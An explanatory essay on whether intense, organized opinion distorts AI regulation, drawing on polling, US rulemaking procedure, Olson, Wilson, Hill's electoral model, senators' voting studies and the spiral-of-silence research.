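# Does the intensity of organized opinion distort how AI risks are regulated?

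## What would it mean for loud opinion to distort AI regulation?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through statutes passed by legislatures and the detailed rules agencies write to put those statutes into effect. Members of the public can try to influence both, but most people will answer a pollster's question about AI and otherwise do nothing. A few campaign against a data center near their home, hire lobbyists, write to agencies or choose a candidate based on AI alone. The worry is that officials then spend their limited time on the AI risks with the loudest opponents, while risks likely to do more harm wait. Most research on the question concerns the United States.

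Whether loud opinion distorts AI regulation depends on which feature of opinion we mean and what we think the rules should match.

### Direction, intensity and salience

The *direction* of an opinion is whether a person is for or against a policy. On AI regulation in general, the direction of American opinion is fairly clear. In October 2026, the polling project Navigator Research found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more.

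*Intensity* is how much a person cares about a policy, and so how likely they are to vote, donate or write because of it. Opinion on local data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is an example. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of Americans opposed building one where they live and barely a quarter favored it, a little under three to one. Among people with strong views, 48% of Americans were opposed and only 7% in favor, about seven to one. Gallup expected lawsuits and local activism to follow, which an elected official who looked only at the overall split would have underestimated.

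*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) separates the direction of an opinion from its intensity by assigning each person a number between −1 and 1 for each proposed reform. The sign shows whether the person favors or opposes the reform. The absolute value is the intensity, and the higher it is, the likelier the person is to act on their opinion when doing so takes time, money or effort. People at 0.1 and 0.9 would therefore give the same answer to a yes-or-no poll, but only the person at 0.9 is likely to give up an evening to support the reform.

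Nobody can observe that number, so the researchers compared three ways of estimating it in a representative US sample. One group rated how strongly they favored or opposed ten policies. Another group did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The remaining group received 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies. The price rose with the square of the number of votes on a policy, so one vote cost 1 credit, two cost 4, and ten used the whole budget. This limit kept respondents from claiming to care deeply about everything, as they could on an ordinary survey. Respondents then had chances to act, for instance by donating to a gun control charity or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. The plain ratings predicted action reasonably well, the importance question helped somewhat, and the credit budget gave the most consistent improvement.

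*Salience* is how prominent an issue is in public attention. Navigator Research measures it by asking people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, still far behind inflation and the cost of living at 61%. Over the same ten months, the share wanting more regulation rose by six points, so the salience of AI tripled while the direction of opinion barely changed. The direction of opinion can change more on a narrower question. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) found that opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

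### Mass opinion and organized opinion

All the figures so far describe mass opinion, the views of the whole population, including people who would never volunteer them. Pollsters measure it by choosing whom to ask. For example, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, based on the answers of 2,140 members of a randomly recruited panel.

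*Organized opinion* consists of views that people express through groups that coordinate members, money or messages, such as companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups. The speakers are self-selected. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments that people and organizations had sent to US federal agencies in 40 proceedings about AI. To find the substantive ones, they discarded 10,452 comments under two pages long, four-fifths of which came from individuals, and then removed near-identical letters from organized campaigns, among other things. They kept 2,664. The full collection included two very different kinds of organized opinion, long documents written by trade associations' staff and form letters signed by campaign groups' supporters.

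Organized opinion and intense opinion only partly overlap. A company's lawyer may write a forceful comment because the company pays for it, without caring about the subject. But many of the 48% who strongly oppose a local data center have presumably never joined an organized group.

### How opinion reaches a rule

Elections are the broadest way for opinion to influence AI regulation, but also the least precise. Candidates hold positions on dozens of issues, so voting for the party closer to one's views on AI often means giving way on something else. In Labow's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. An issue on which so many people trust neither party decides few votes overall, though a small group who vote only on that issue can still matter a great deal in a close race.

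Legislative lobbying is narrower. Tran and colleagues describe firms and interest groups spending heavily for access to Congress, where they can shape a law before it reaches the agency that will carry it out. Much of this happens in meetings that outsiders cannot observe.

U.S. agencies, by contrast, have a formal public channel called *notice and comment*. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and legal authority, and invites written comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days. The comments go into a docket, the public file on the proposal. The agency must consider them, and may then drop the rule, change it or keep it. When it issues the final rule, it must explain the rule's basis and purpose and answer the major criticisms. For rules with large economic effects or important policy consequences, it must also estimate costs and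 benefits. The Office of the Federal Register says in *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) that an agency may not base a final rule on how many comments supported or opposed it.

The Administrative Procedure Act tells agencies only to consider comments, not to answer them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that courts long treated a reply as part of reasoned decision-making, but in 2015 the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty under the Act, limited to "significant" comments. Courts commonly count a comment as significant if it is relevant and if accepting it would require a change to the rule. Agencies may pass over points that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document. A single letter that finds an error in an agency's cost estimate thus requires a fuller answer than a thousand postcards reading "ban this."

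A court can suspend a rule if the agency fails to answer an objection to it. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to cut air pollution that crosses state borders, because the majority thought the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly answered an industry objection about what would happen if the plan covered fewer states. Justice Barrett, in dissent, found only one comment in a large file that had raised the point, and she thought it was ambiguous.

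Official advice is less settled on whether agencies may give any weight to the number of comments. The *Commenter's Checklist* on the government's comment website reminds the public that the process is not a vote. But in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, expressly left open what consideration, "if any," agencies should give to the number of comments on one side. Staff practice may also differ from the guidance.

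In a *request for information*, an agency asks for views before it has proposed any rule. It has no duty to respond to the comments it receives, and the result may be a report, a guidance document, or nothing.

Organized groups can also apply pressure before the comment procedure begins, when an agency decides which problems deserve a rule. The ban on counting comments applies to the text of a final rule, not to this earlier decision. The Office of the Federal Register lists what agencies may weigh when making it: accidents, new data, staff studies, directives from the president, recommendations from congressional committees, and petitions and lawsuits from interest groups, companies and members of the public. Petitions and lawsuits favor those organized enough to file them. A risk that has not yet caused an accident, and that nobody has petitioned about, has fewer ways onto an agency's agenda.

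### Three yardsticks for distortion

A distortion is a departure from something, and people who complain about distorted regulation do not all have the same thing in mind.

On the *majority yardstick*, rules should match what most people want. Everyone counts equally, however little they care, which has the appeal of political equality. But pollsters seldom ask about the choices officials face. An agency can't work out where to start just from knowing that people want "more regulation." Even asking about specific concerns may not help much. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two worries about AI, the most common answer, at 44%, was a category that combined scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity.

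The *stake-weighted yardstick* also starts from what people want, but weights each person's wish by how much they stand to gain or lose. A small group facing ruin can then rightly outweigh a large group facing a nuisance. Intensity of opinion is the obvious proxy for stakes, and some evidence suggests it works when measured well. Cavaillé and colleagues found that ordinary ratings did little to distinguish respondents who would personally benefit from a policy from those who would not, while votes bought with a fixed budget of credits did separate the two groups. They also concede that two people who each spend nine credits on an issue may not care about it equally, a problem no survey has solved. And people who have a great deal at stake without knowing it will not feel strongly about the issue.

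The *expected-harm yardstick* measures whether regulators give the most attention to the largest risks, ranked by probability times severity, regardless of what people want. American rulemaking already leans this way in principle. According to a guide to commenting from the think tank Brookings (2018), regulations must rest on law, facts and analysis, including costs and benefits, and not on popularity. But a cost-benefit analysis compares one proposal with its alternatives, so it doesn't show whether some other risk deserved the effort more.

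A hypothetical case shows how much the standards can differ. A country of 100 million adults faces two AI risks, and its agency has time to write only one rule this year. A rule on either risk would eliminate it, and both rules would cost the same.

| | Voice-cloning scams | Power grid failure |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Scammers use AI voices to take $500 each from 2 million people a year | An AI system that runs one region's grid has a 1-in-200 chance each year of a failure costing $800 billion |
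| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Who bears it | All 100 million adults, $10 each on average | The 20 million adults in the region, $200 each on average |

Suppose everyone knows these figures. The 80 million people outside the region have nothing to fear from the grid, so they want the scam rule. The 20 million inside it want the grid rule. By the majority yardstick, the scam rule wins four to one. Weighted by stakes, it loses, because its supporters have $10 each at stake, or $800 million in all, while its opponents have $190 each, or $3.8 billion. It also does worse on expected harm. Now suppose the 20 million organize, lobby the legislature hard and get the grid rule. Someone who believes in majority rule would say a loud minority had distorted regulation, but by either of the other yardsticks the minority corrected a mistake.

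Suppose instead that the people in the region mistakenly believe the chance of a failure is 1 in 20,000. Each of them then estimates their expected loss from the grid at $2 a year, less than they lose to scams, and joins everyone else in wanting the scam rule. The rule now has unanimous support, so it passes the majority yardstick. It also passes the stake-weighted yardstick if the weights come from what people think they have at stake. It is still as wrong as before by expected harm, because the actual risk is the same. The stake-weighted and expected-harm yardsticks agree when people know their own risks, at least if losses are added up in money and every dollar counts the same, but they diverge when people are mistaken.

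Real opinion about AI's rarest and worst outcomes does not quite fit either version. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that Jain (2026) discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Most of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore ranked other issues higher, and not because they underrated the probability. Some of them may not mean it, since a survey answer has no consequences for them. Jain argues that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, which would tilt organized opinion toward frequent harms even if everyone acted in good faith. The 2 million scam victims know who they are and can testify, sue and form an association, while the grid case has no victims yet who could do the same.

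Expected harm alone does not determine which risk an agency should regulate first, either. In the example, both rules cost the same and worked equally well. In practice, a modest rule against a smaller risk may prevent more harm than an expensive rule that barely reduces a larger one, so an agency that starts with the smaller risk is not necessarily giving in to loud opinion.

### Why expected harm is hard to measure for AI

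The risk of a frequent harm can be estimated by counting cases, as banks and police can do with scams. The most severe harms have little or no record, and a few years without one are almost no evidence of how likely they are.

Even an honest official with a perfect memory could not tell from experience with the grid which rule to write. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 200 a year, a decade passes without one about 95% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 20,000, a decade passes without one about 99.95% of the time. Ten years without a failure are therefore almost equally compatible with both, yet the grid is four times as large a problem as the scams at the higher chance and one twenty-fifth as large at the lower.

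Engineers in older industries estimate the chance of a disaster from the failure rates of parts that have failed many times. AI developers cannot break a system's judgment into parts with known failure rates, and they replace their systems so often that a clean record may belong to a model nobody uses any more. Tran and colleagues point out that AI capabilities advance faster than the evidence of their effects, and that no single body can form an expert consensus.

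Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of it each year amounts to 8,000 expected deaths annually, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance amounts to 800,000. No historical record could help anyone choose between those two guesses, and the risk's rank depends entirely on which one is used. Any claim that loud opinion has pulled regulators away from the largest AI risks therefore rests in part on a guess about how likely it is that something will happen that never has before.

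## Why can a small, intense group defeat a larger, milder one?

Even if elected officials could measure every AI risk exactly, they would still have a reason to favor intense minorities, because they need votes. The best-known American example is gun control. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people, most of them children, at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Polls afterward put support for wider background checks on gun buyers at 90%, but a proposal to strengthen the checks failed in the Senate in April 2013. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) quotes President Obama's explanation that supporters outnumbered opponents, but the opponents stayed focused on this one issue at election time.

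Scholars had been working on parts of that explanation since the 1950s.

### Why numbers do not turn into power

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked what should happen when a minority wants its policy much more strongly than the majority wants the opposite. Giving everyone one equal vote doesn't capture that difference. Hill (2022) notes in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* that Dahl blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about what to do with the western lands. Dahl also saw that officials can't solve the problem by asking people how much they care, because some people don't know and anyone who expects policy to follow the answers has a reason to exaggerate. Quadratic voting, the system of rising prices that Cavaillé and colleagues tested, is one attempt to get around this.

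The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may not try to get its way. People who benefit from a law do so whether or not they helped to pass it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group whose members each have a lot at stake.

Suppose a rule would save each of 100 million adults $10 and cost each of five companies $100 million. The total savings would be $1 billion and the total costs $500 million. Either side can run a lobbying campaign for $2 million. Any one of the companies would be willing to pay for the whole campaign if it raised the chance of defeating the rule by more than two percentage points. If 100,000 adults gave $20 each, they could raise the same sum, but each would be spending twice what the rule could save them. If all 100 million gave two cents, each would pay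 far less than the $10 they could save. But each would still do better by keeping the two cents, since one missing contribution wouldn't affect the campaign.

Large groups do organize, and Olson explained this by the *selective incentives* they offer, benefits that only members receive. AARP, the American association for people over 50, recruits mainly this way, and some unions can require workers to join. *Extreme Voices* (Claassen and Nicholson 2013) describes two further motives that later scholars added: the company of other members and the satisfaction of expressing a political view. Someone who joins to express a view doesn't need a financial stake or much hope of changing the outcome.

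### Where AI rules fall in Wilson's matrix

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Each combination produces a different kind of politics. The AI examples below are illustrative and do not come from Wilson.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | *Interest-group politics*: a limit on data centers near homes | *Client politics*: a tax break for data centers |
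| **Benefits go to many** | *Entrepreneurial politics*: a safety rule for frontier AI | *Majoritarian politics*: a taxpayer-funded effort against voice-cloning scams |

If a rule made companies test frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, before releasing it, a handful of developers would pay for the tests. The benefit, a somewhat lower chance of disaster, would be spread among everyone in amounts too small to notice. By Olson's reasoning, the developers will organize and the public will not. Wilson thought such rules could still pass if a politician, journalist or campaigner took up the unorganized public's cause, often with the help of a scandal or disaster. His examples included American car-safety and anti-pollution laws. A frontier AI rule is harder to promote this way if the disaster it is meant to prevent has never happened.

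A limit on data centers near homes has organized groups on both sides. The neighbors would avoid noise and construction, while the company, the builders and the landowner hoping to sell would lose money. Wilson expected open conflict in such cases, with the result depending on each side's strength. Neighbors have an advantage over most beneficiaries of regulation because they live near each other and can find out who else is affected.

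Wilson's categories depend on how people perceive costs and benefits, so a rule can move from one category to another even if its text stays the same. If households across a state come to believe that data centers raise their electricity bills, the perceived benefits of a limit spread far beyond the neighborhood. The frontier rule can shift too, because a few people who are convinced that AI may kill them will campaign as hard as if the benefits went to them alone.

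The matrix helps predict who will organize, but it doesn't explain why a candidate, who needs more votes than their opponent, would side with the smaller group.

### Hill's model of an election

Hill, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, offers an answer in the book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022). A majority is *frustrated* when it fails to get the policy it prefers. In the chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, Hill assumes away the usual explanations to show that competition for votes and differences in intensity are enough on their own to frustrate a majority.

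The formal model has two candidates, who want only votes, and three voters. Two voters favor a policy and one opposes it. The candidates know this, but they do not know how much each voter cares. Getting the preferred policy is worth 1 to a mild voter and more than 2 to an intense one; Hill's numerical example uses 6. Events then run in this order:

1. Each voter learns privately whether they are mild or intense.
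2. Each decides whether to take some costly political action, such as donating money or attending meetings.
3. The candidates see who acted, and commit to a position.
4. The voters choose a candidate, partly for the policy and partly for other reasons, which the model treats as random.

The random part makes every vote uncertain, but candidates can be surer how an intense voter will respond than how a mild one will. In Hill's example, the random part ranges over 20 units. If only one candidate takes an intense voter's side, that voter becomes 6/20, or 30 percentage points, more likely to choose that candidate. For a mild voter, the increase is 1/20, or 5 points. A candidate therefore gains 0.1 expected votes by siding with two mild supporters of the policy and 0.3 by siding with the one intense opponent, so both candidates oppose the policy. In general, with three voters, the minority wins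 when its intensity exceeds the combined intensity of the other two.

The same reasoning works for an electorate of any size. Call a group's *vote swing* the amount by which a member's chance of voting for a candidate rises, on average, when that candidate takes the group's side and not the opposite one. If the minority makes up a share *m* of all voters, it wins when

*m* × (minority's swing) > (1 − *m*) × (majority's swing),

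which is the same as

(minority's swing) ÷ (majority's swing) > (1 − *m*) ÷ *m*.

Suppose 60 of 100 voters mildly favor a rule and 40 strongly oppose it. Taking a voter's side raises a candidate's chance of getting that person's vote by 1 percentage point for supporters and 5 points for opponents. Backing the rule then gains the candidate 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 votes, and opposing it gains 40 × 0.05 = 2.0. Opposing the rule gains 1.4 more votes, even though most voters want the rule. With groups of these sizes, opposing the rule gains more votes whenever the effect on opponents is more than 1.5 times the effect on supporters, and here it is five times.

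The size of the minority still matters. A 10% minority needs a ratio of nine, so it loses with the same swings, 0.5 votes to 0.9. A ratio of five is enough only for minorities larger than a sixth of the electorate.

Strong feelings are also not enough to produce a large swing. People who care passionately about an issue but would never vote against their party or stay home on election day have a swing close to zero, so a candidate gains almost nothing by pleasing them.

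### What costly action tells candidates

Candidates can apply this rule only if they can tell who is intense, and anybody can claim to be. Political action that takes effort helps them tell, because only people who care a lot find it worthwhile. In Hill's example each voter has a one-in-four chance of being intense, so both supporters are mild with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. An opponent who convinces the candidates that they are intense will win in those 56% of cases. That chance of winning is worth 0.56 to a mild opponent and about 3.4 to an intense one. If the effort of acting is equivalent to a loss of 0.56, a mild opponent gains nothing by faking, while an intense one comes out about 2.8 ahead. Intense supporters also have a reason to act, so that candidates don't mistake them for mild ones.

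Hill finds that the majority can do worse when fewer than about 30% of voters are intense. Another pattern can then be stable, in which intense opponents act and supporters stay quiet however much they care. Candidates give in to an opponent who acts because they assume that the silent supporters are probably mild. But if one in four voters is intense, there is about a 44% chance that at least one of the two supporters is intense, and in those cases the candidates would have won more votes by siding with the majority. They make this mistake even though everyone in the model behaves rationally.

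Olson's problem returns when the three voters become 100 million, because one person's letter then barely changes what a candidate believes. To keep the result, Hill assumes that candidates treat a group as intense only if every member acts, which makes each member decisive. Real candidates don't reason that way. Organizations probably solve much of the problem instead. Bouton and colleagues suggest that single-issue groups tell their members how politicians have voted, and remind politicians that those members will vote on that issue alone.

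### Senators' votes as elections approach

Bouton and colleagues tested whether intense minorities influence legislators. US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so on any given vote only some senators are close to an election. If intense voters exert their influence through elections, senators should move toward those voters' positions in the last two years of a term.

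The researchers studied votes on guns (1994–2012), the environment (1971–2012) and abortion (1997–2012), using lists of votes compiled by campaign groups. In Gallup surveys from 2017, fewer than 3% of Americans named the environment as the country's most important problem, fewer than 2% named guns and fewer than 0.5% named abortion. The issues differ in who cares most. Gun-rights supporters were far better organized than supporters of gun control, environmentalists had no equally focused opponents, and abortion had two strong camps of similar size.

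| Issue | Strongest single-issue voters | Change in senators' votes in the last two years of a term |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | Gun-rights supporters | Democrats 7 to 10 points more likely to vote for gun rights |
| Environment | Environmentalists | Republicans 1.3 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for protection |
| Abortion | Both sides | No detectable change in either party |

The lower environmental figures come from comparing each senator only with their own votes at other times. In that comparison, the effect narrowly missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The gun effect held up in both kinds of comparison and is large enough to matter in a close vote, although party matters far more. Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights, so the approach of an election closed roughly a fifth of that gap.

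Several checks support the idea that senators were thinking about re-election. Retiring Democrats did not move toward gun rights, and retiring Republicans did not become greener. Democrats in the safest seats shifted by about four points or less on guns, compared with 9 to 12 for other Democrats. The contrast is less sharp on the environment, where Republicans in safe seats shifted by up to 1.6 points, compared with 2 to 3 for other Republicans. The shifts in safe seats could be due to chance in both parties, but there are few such seats, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

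The size of the minority also mattered. The researchers estimated it from each state's subscriptions to gun magazines for guns, and from membership of large green organizations for the environment. Senators changed their votes only where the group was of intermediate size. This is consistent with senators weighing how many votes a group could swing. A senator can ignore a tiny group throughout the term and will side with a very large one from the start, so the election date makes a difference only for groups in between.

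Money probably does not explain these results. Lobbying spending on guns was about 2% of what the finance and insurance industry spent on lobbying, and lobbying spending on the environment was about 3.5%. The study is therefore good evidence about the power of votes, but a weaker guide to frontier AI rules, whose main opponents are companies with large budgets and few voters of their own. Neighbors fighting a data center are more like gun-rights supporters.

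### How small the groups are

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people have no settled opinion on most policies, but that each issue has an *issue public*, a small part of the population with settled, strong views on it. In *Issue Publics* (2023), Ryan and Ehlinger develop a new way to identify these groups and conclude that they exist, but are smaller and have narrower concerns than earlier scholars assumed. They also think researchers have therefore underestimated how much issues matter in elections, because a study of the whole electorate can easily miss a few people who vote on one narrow question.

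Many people care intensely about some issue, but they are spread across so many issues that each group is small. *Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, used a representative 2025 Canadian survey of more than 6,000 people and found that 45% could name a specific local issue they cared deeply about. The paper sorted the answers into 32 issue publics, on subjects ranging from housing to snow removal. If each person named one issue, the groups average about 1.4% of respondents.

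To meet the vote-swing condition, a 2% minority needs a swing more than 49 times the majority's. If its own swing is 5%, it wins only where the majority's is below about 0.1%. That can happen on technical questions that most voters never hear about, where the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found business most likely to prevail. Winning is much harder once an issue gets into the news and even a few people in the majority start to care.

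An issue public can also grow quickly. *The Development of an Issue Public*, a preprint that uses Taylor Swift fans as its test case, describes two stages. People first share a nonpolitical interest, then learn from some event that a political issue affects it. Homeowners near a proposed data center fit this description well, because the announcement of the project serves as the event.

### Do groups speak for people who share their concern?

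Officials mostly hear from the people in a minority who join organizations, and Claassen and Nicholson tested whether these people are typical of the minority as a whole. They mainly used a 2006 survey of 36,500 American adults, with a 2004 survey for questions about guns. For each of ten groups, they compared members with non-members who shared a relevant trait. For example, they compared members of the National Rifle Association (NRA) with gun owners who did not belong to it.

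The table shows average opinion for six of the groups. A score of 0 is the most conservative answer, 1 is the most liberal, and 0.5 is neutral.

| Group and issue | Members | Non-members with the shared trait | Rest of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA, gun control | 0.48 | 0.68 (gun owners) | 0.86 |
| National Right to Life, abortion | 0.18 | 0.52 (born-again Christians and Catholics) | 0.78 |
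| AARP, privatizing Social Security | 0.62 | 0.47 (people over 50) | 0.43 |
| Veterans of Foreign Wars, the Iraq War | 0.45 | 0.51 (people with military service) | 0.60 |
| Unions, the minimum wage | 0.80 | 0.73 (employed people) | 0.79 |
| Sierra Club, global warming | 0.97 | 0.88 (liberals) | 0.49 |

Members differed significantly from non-members in every comparison. On six of ten issues the two were on opposite sides of neutral, and on the other four the members were more extreme. A legislator who relied on the groups to represent everyone who shared their concern would often have picked the wrong side. Some of these reversals were slight, though. Veterans of Foreign Wars members and other people with military service were on opposite sides on the Iraq War, but both were close to neutral, while the gap on abortion was much wider.

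When the researchers then adjusted for age, income, education, party, ideology and other characteristics, most of the differences shrank, mainly because strong partisans are more likely to join. Income and education explained little. The remaining differences were largest in groups that people join to express a view. NRA members were still 22 points more likely than similar gun owners to give the most conservative answer on banning assault weapons, and Sierra Club members were 19 points more likely than similar liberals to give the most liberal answer on global warming. The difference was 3 points for unions and 8 for AARP.

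This comparison is limited because owning a gun or being over 50 is not the same as caring intensely about gun laws or Social Security, so some non-members may have been less interested. But it does show that officials can't infer the views of everyone affected from the views of those who join. If the same holds for AI, the groups that people join out of conviction, including those that campaign against AI or about its catastrophic risks, are the most likely to want more than others who share their worry. For example, a residents' association might demand a ban on data centers when most of the neighbors would accept limits on noise.

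### Can a frustrated majority be well represented?

Hill does not regard every frustrated majority as a failure of democracy. A candidate who sides with 40 people who care deeply against 60 who hardly care is still responding to voters. Hill also tries to measure whether society gains, by adding up what the policy is worth to the three voters and subtracting what they spend on political action. By this measure, society does better with political action than without it when intense voters care more than five times as much as mild ones.

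The figure of five is easiest to understand when fewer than half of voters are intense. Each time the minority wins, the two mild supporters lose 1 each, and the three voters together spend an average of 3 on political action, because they often act in elections where it doesn't change the outcome. The minority's gain has to cover this total of 5. The majority always does worse than it would if nobody could signal intensity, so the result is a loss by the majority yardstick, but it can be a gain by the stake-weighted yardstick.

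Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023), reviewing Hill's *Frustrated Majorities*, find the model well built but doubt that it describes real elections. Hill assumes that candidates know which side voters are on and are unsure only how strongly they feel. The reviewers point to research showing that politicians often misjudge what their constituents want, perhaps because they infer it from the same letters and donations that are supposed to reveal intensity. They also ask whether anyone could use the theory to predict when a majority will lose, rather than only explain the loss afterward, and what to conclude about people who lack the means to act.

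They also argue that institutions frustrate many majorities even when intensity plays no part. The background-check proposal, for example, got 54 of 100 votes in the Senate but needed 60 under the Senate's rules. Under a simple majority rule, the 90% would have won that vote.

Hill answered in *Response to Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis, and Keith Gaddie's Review* that the main result does not depend on hidden intensity. Even candidates who knew exactly what every voter wanted, and how strongly, would sometimes side with an intense minority. Hill agrees that the book does not cover candidates who are mistaken about voters' positions, and does not claim that it is necessarily good when a majority loses. Political action that harms others, such as a protest that turns violent, would also need a larger benefit to justify it.

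The reply does not answer the reviewers' question about cost. The model assumes that an action is an equal sacrifice for everyone, so it treats the action as a measure of how much a person cares. But a $500 donation is a much larger sacrifice for a warehouse worker than for an executive, and candidates who treat the two alike will overestimate how much the executive cares. The calculation also cannot correct voters' mistakes about their own stakes, so candidates could respond perfectly to intensity and still neglect a severe AI risk that few people believe in.

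## Do people with quieter views fall silent, and do officials misread them?

In Hill's model, candidates assume that voters who take no action probably don't care much. But people may also keep quiet because they think everyone around them disagrees. Officials who go by what they hear would then misjudge both which side is larger and how much each side cares, and a minority could get its way because it sounded like the majority.

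### The spiral of silence

The best-known account of this kind of silence is Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's *The Spiral of Silence* (1974). Noelle-Neumann, who directed a polling institute in West Germany, wanted to explain how one opinion comes to dominate in public. The process runs in a loop:

1. People fear isolation. The evidence came partly from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which many people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line because everyone else in the room had given it.
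2. They guess the climate of opinion, meaning how many people hold each view and which view is gaining ground. They go by what they see around them and, on matters outside their own lives, mostly by the mass media.
3. Those who think their view is winning speak up. Those who think it is losing keep quiet.
4. The silence changes the climate. The quieter view now seems rarer than it is, so more of its supporters stop talking, and some people change their minds.

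A mistaken guess can therefore come true, because a majority that believes it is losing may go quiet and start to shrink.

Noelle-Neumann thought expectations about the future mattered more than impressions of the present. In January 1971, West Germans divided almost evenly on whether to recognize East Germany as a state. Roughly half of each side thought most people agreed with them, but 70% of supporters expected their side to grow over the next year, compared with 29% of opponents. By this theory, the supporters would talk more freely and eventually prevail. About two years later, the two states signed a treaty.

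To find out who would speak up, the institute's interviewers asked people whether they would join in if other passengers on a long train journey began to discuss a controversial subject. In almost 10,000 interviews, 36% said yes, 51% said no and the rest were undecided.

The most striking result is from August 1972, when the institute compared two groups who both expected socialism to take hold in West Germany. Of the 229 people who welcomed the prospect, 53% would have joined a conversation about it, compared with 28% of the 388 who thought it a danger. The side that felt it was losing was therefore larger but quieter. The gap remained among people interested in politics (67% to 43%) and among those who were not (34% to 16%). However, Noelle-Neumann did not report the comparison by age, and people under 30 were generally much more willing to talk than people over 60. If young people were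 also more likely to welcome socialism, part of the gap would reflect age rather than fear.

On two of the twelve subjects in the surveys, the losing side was at least as willing to talk as the majority. The two groups, minorities of 17% to 25%, were opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss. Noelle-Neumann suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a *hard core* who will not conform or keep quiet. These are the same kind of people who make up issue publics. If mild supporters of an unpopular view fall silent and committed ones don't, officials will hear only from the most determined people on that side.

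### How strong is the effect?

Researchers have tested the theory dozens of times, usually by asking people how much support they think their view has and how willing they are to express it. A *meta-analysis* combines many such studies into one average, in this case a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other.

In 1997, Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan combined 17 studies that used questions like the train test and found a correlation of only .05, according to Em Griffin's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence*. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of .10. The effect was no weaker online than in person, and it did not depend on how many people were listening. It was strongest, at .34, when people talked to family, friends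 or neighbors about "obtrusive" issues, which are those people experience directly.

These correlations are easier to compare as percentages. If half of a population feels outnumbered and half of the whole population would speak up, a correlation of .10 means that 45% of those who feel outnumbered speak up, compared with 55% of those who feel they are in the majority. The last column of the table applies such rates to a population split 60% to 40%, in which both sides wrongly believe that the smaller side is the majority.

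| Correlation | Speak up if they feel outnumbered | Speak up if they feel in the majority | The 60% majority's share of the people speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 (1997 average) | 47.5% | 52.5% | 58% |
| .10 (2018 average) | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| .34 (close ties, obtrusive issues) | 33% | 67% | 42% |

The average effect makes the majority sound slightly smaller than it is, and only the strongest condition makes it sound like a minority. The average effect is also smaller than some ordinary differences between groups in willingness to speak. In Noelle-Neumann's surveys, 48% of people in the best-paid households would have joined the conversation on the train, compared with 26% in the worst-paid. Men were 16 percentage points more willing than women. Officials who listen to whoever speaks up would therefore hear too much from well-off men even if nobody feared isolation.

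Researchers disagree about what to conclude. Fuchs and colleagues (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, found no relationship in their own German survey between people's willingness to speak and whether they thought they were in the majority, and considered the theory's central hypothesis refuted. Glynn and colleagues did not reject the theory, but wanted researchers to observe what people do instead of asking what they would do on an imaginary train. Matthes and colleagues concluded that the relationship was stronger and more robust than earlier work had suggested, but a correlation of .10 is still small.

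Griffin points out that Noelle-Neumann rarely measured whether the silent people were afraid, so they might have been shy, uninterested or polite instead. Griffin also considers Asch's experiments weaker support than they seem, because people could withstand the group when just one other person agreed with them. Scheufele, Shanahan and Lee (2001) tried to fix these problems in a study of opinion on biotechnology by measuring fear of isolation directly and inviting people to a real discussion group. The perceived climate of opinion predicted willingness to speak much better than it had in the 17 earlier studies.

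Most studies also question people only once, so they cannot show a spiral. Causation could run the other way in these studies, since people who talk a lot about their views may attract friends who agree with them. Matthes, in *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, questioned the same people three times about unemployment and found that changes in the perceived climate went together with changes in how openly they spoke. This supports the loop that Noelle-Neumann described, though only on one subject.

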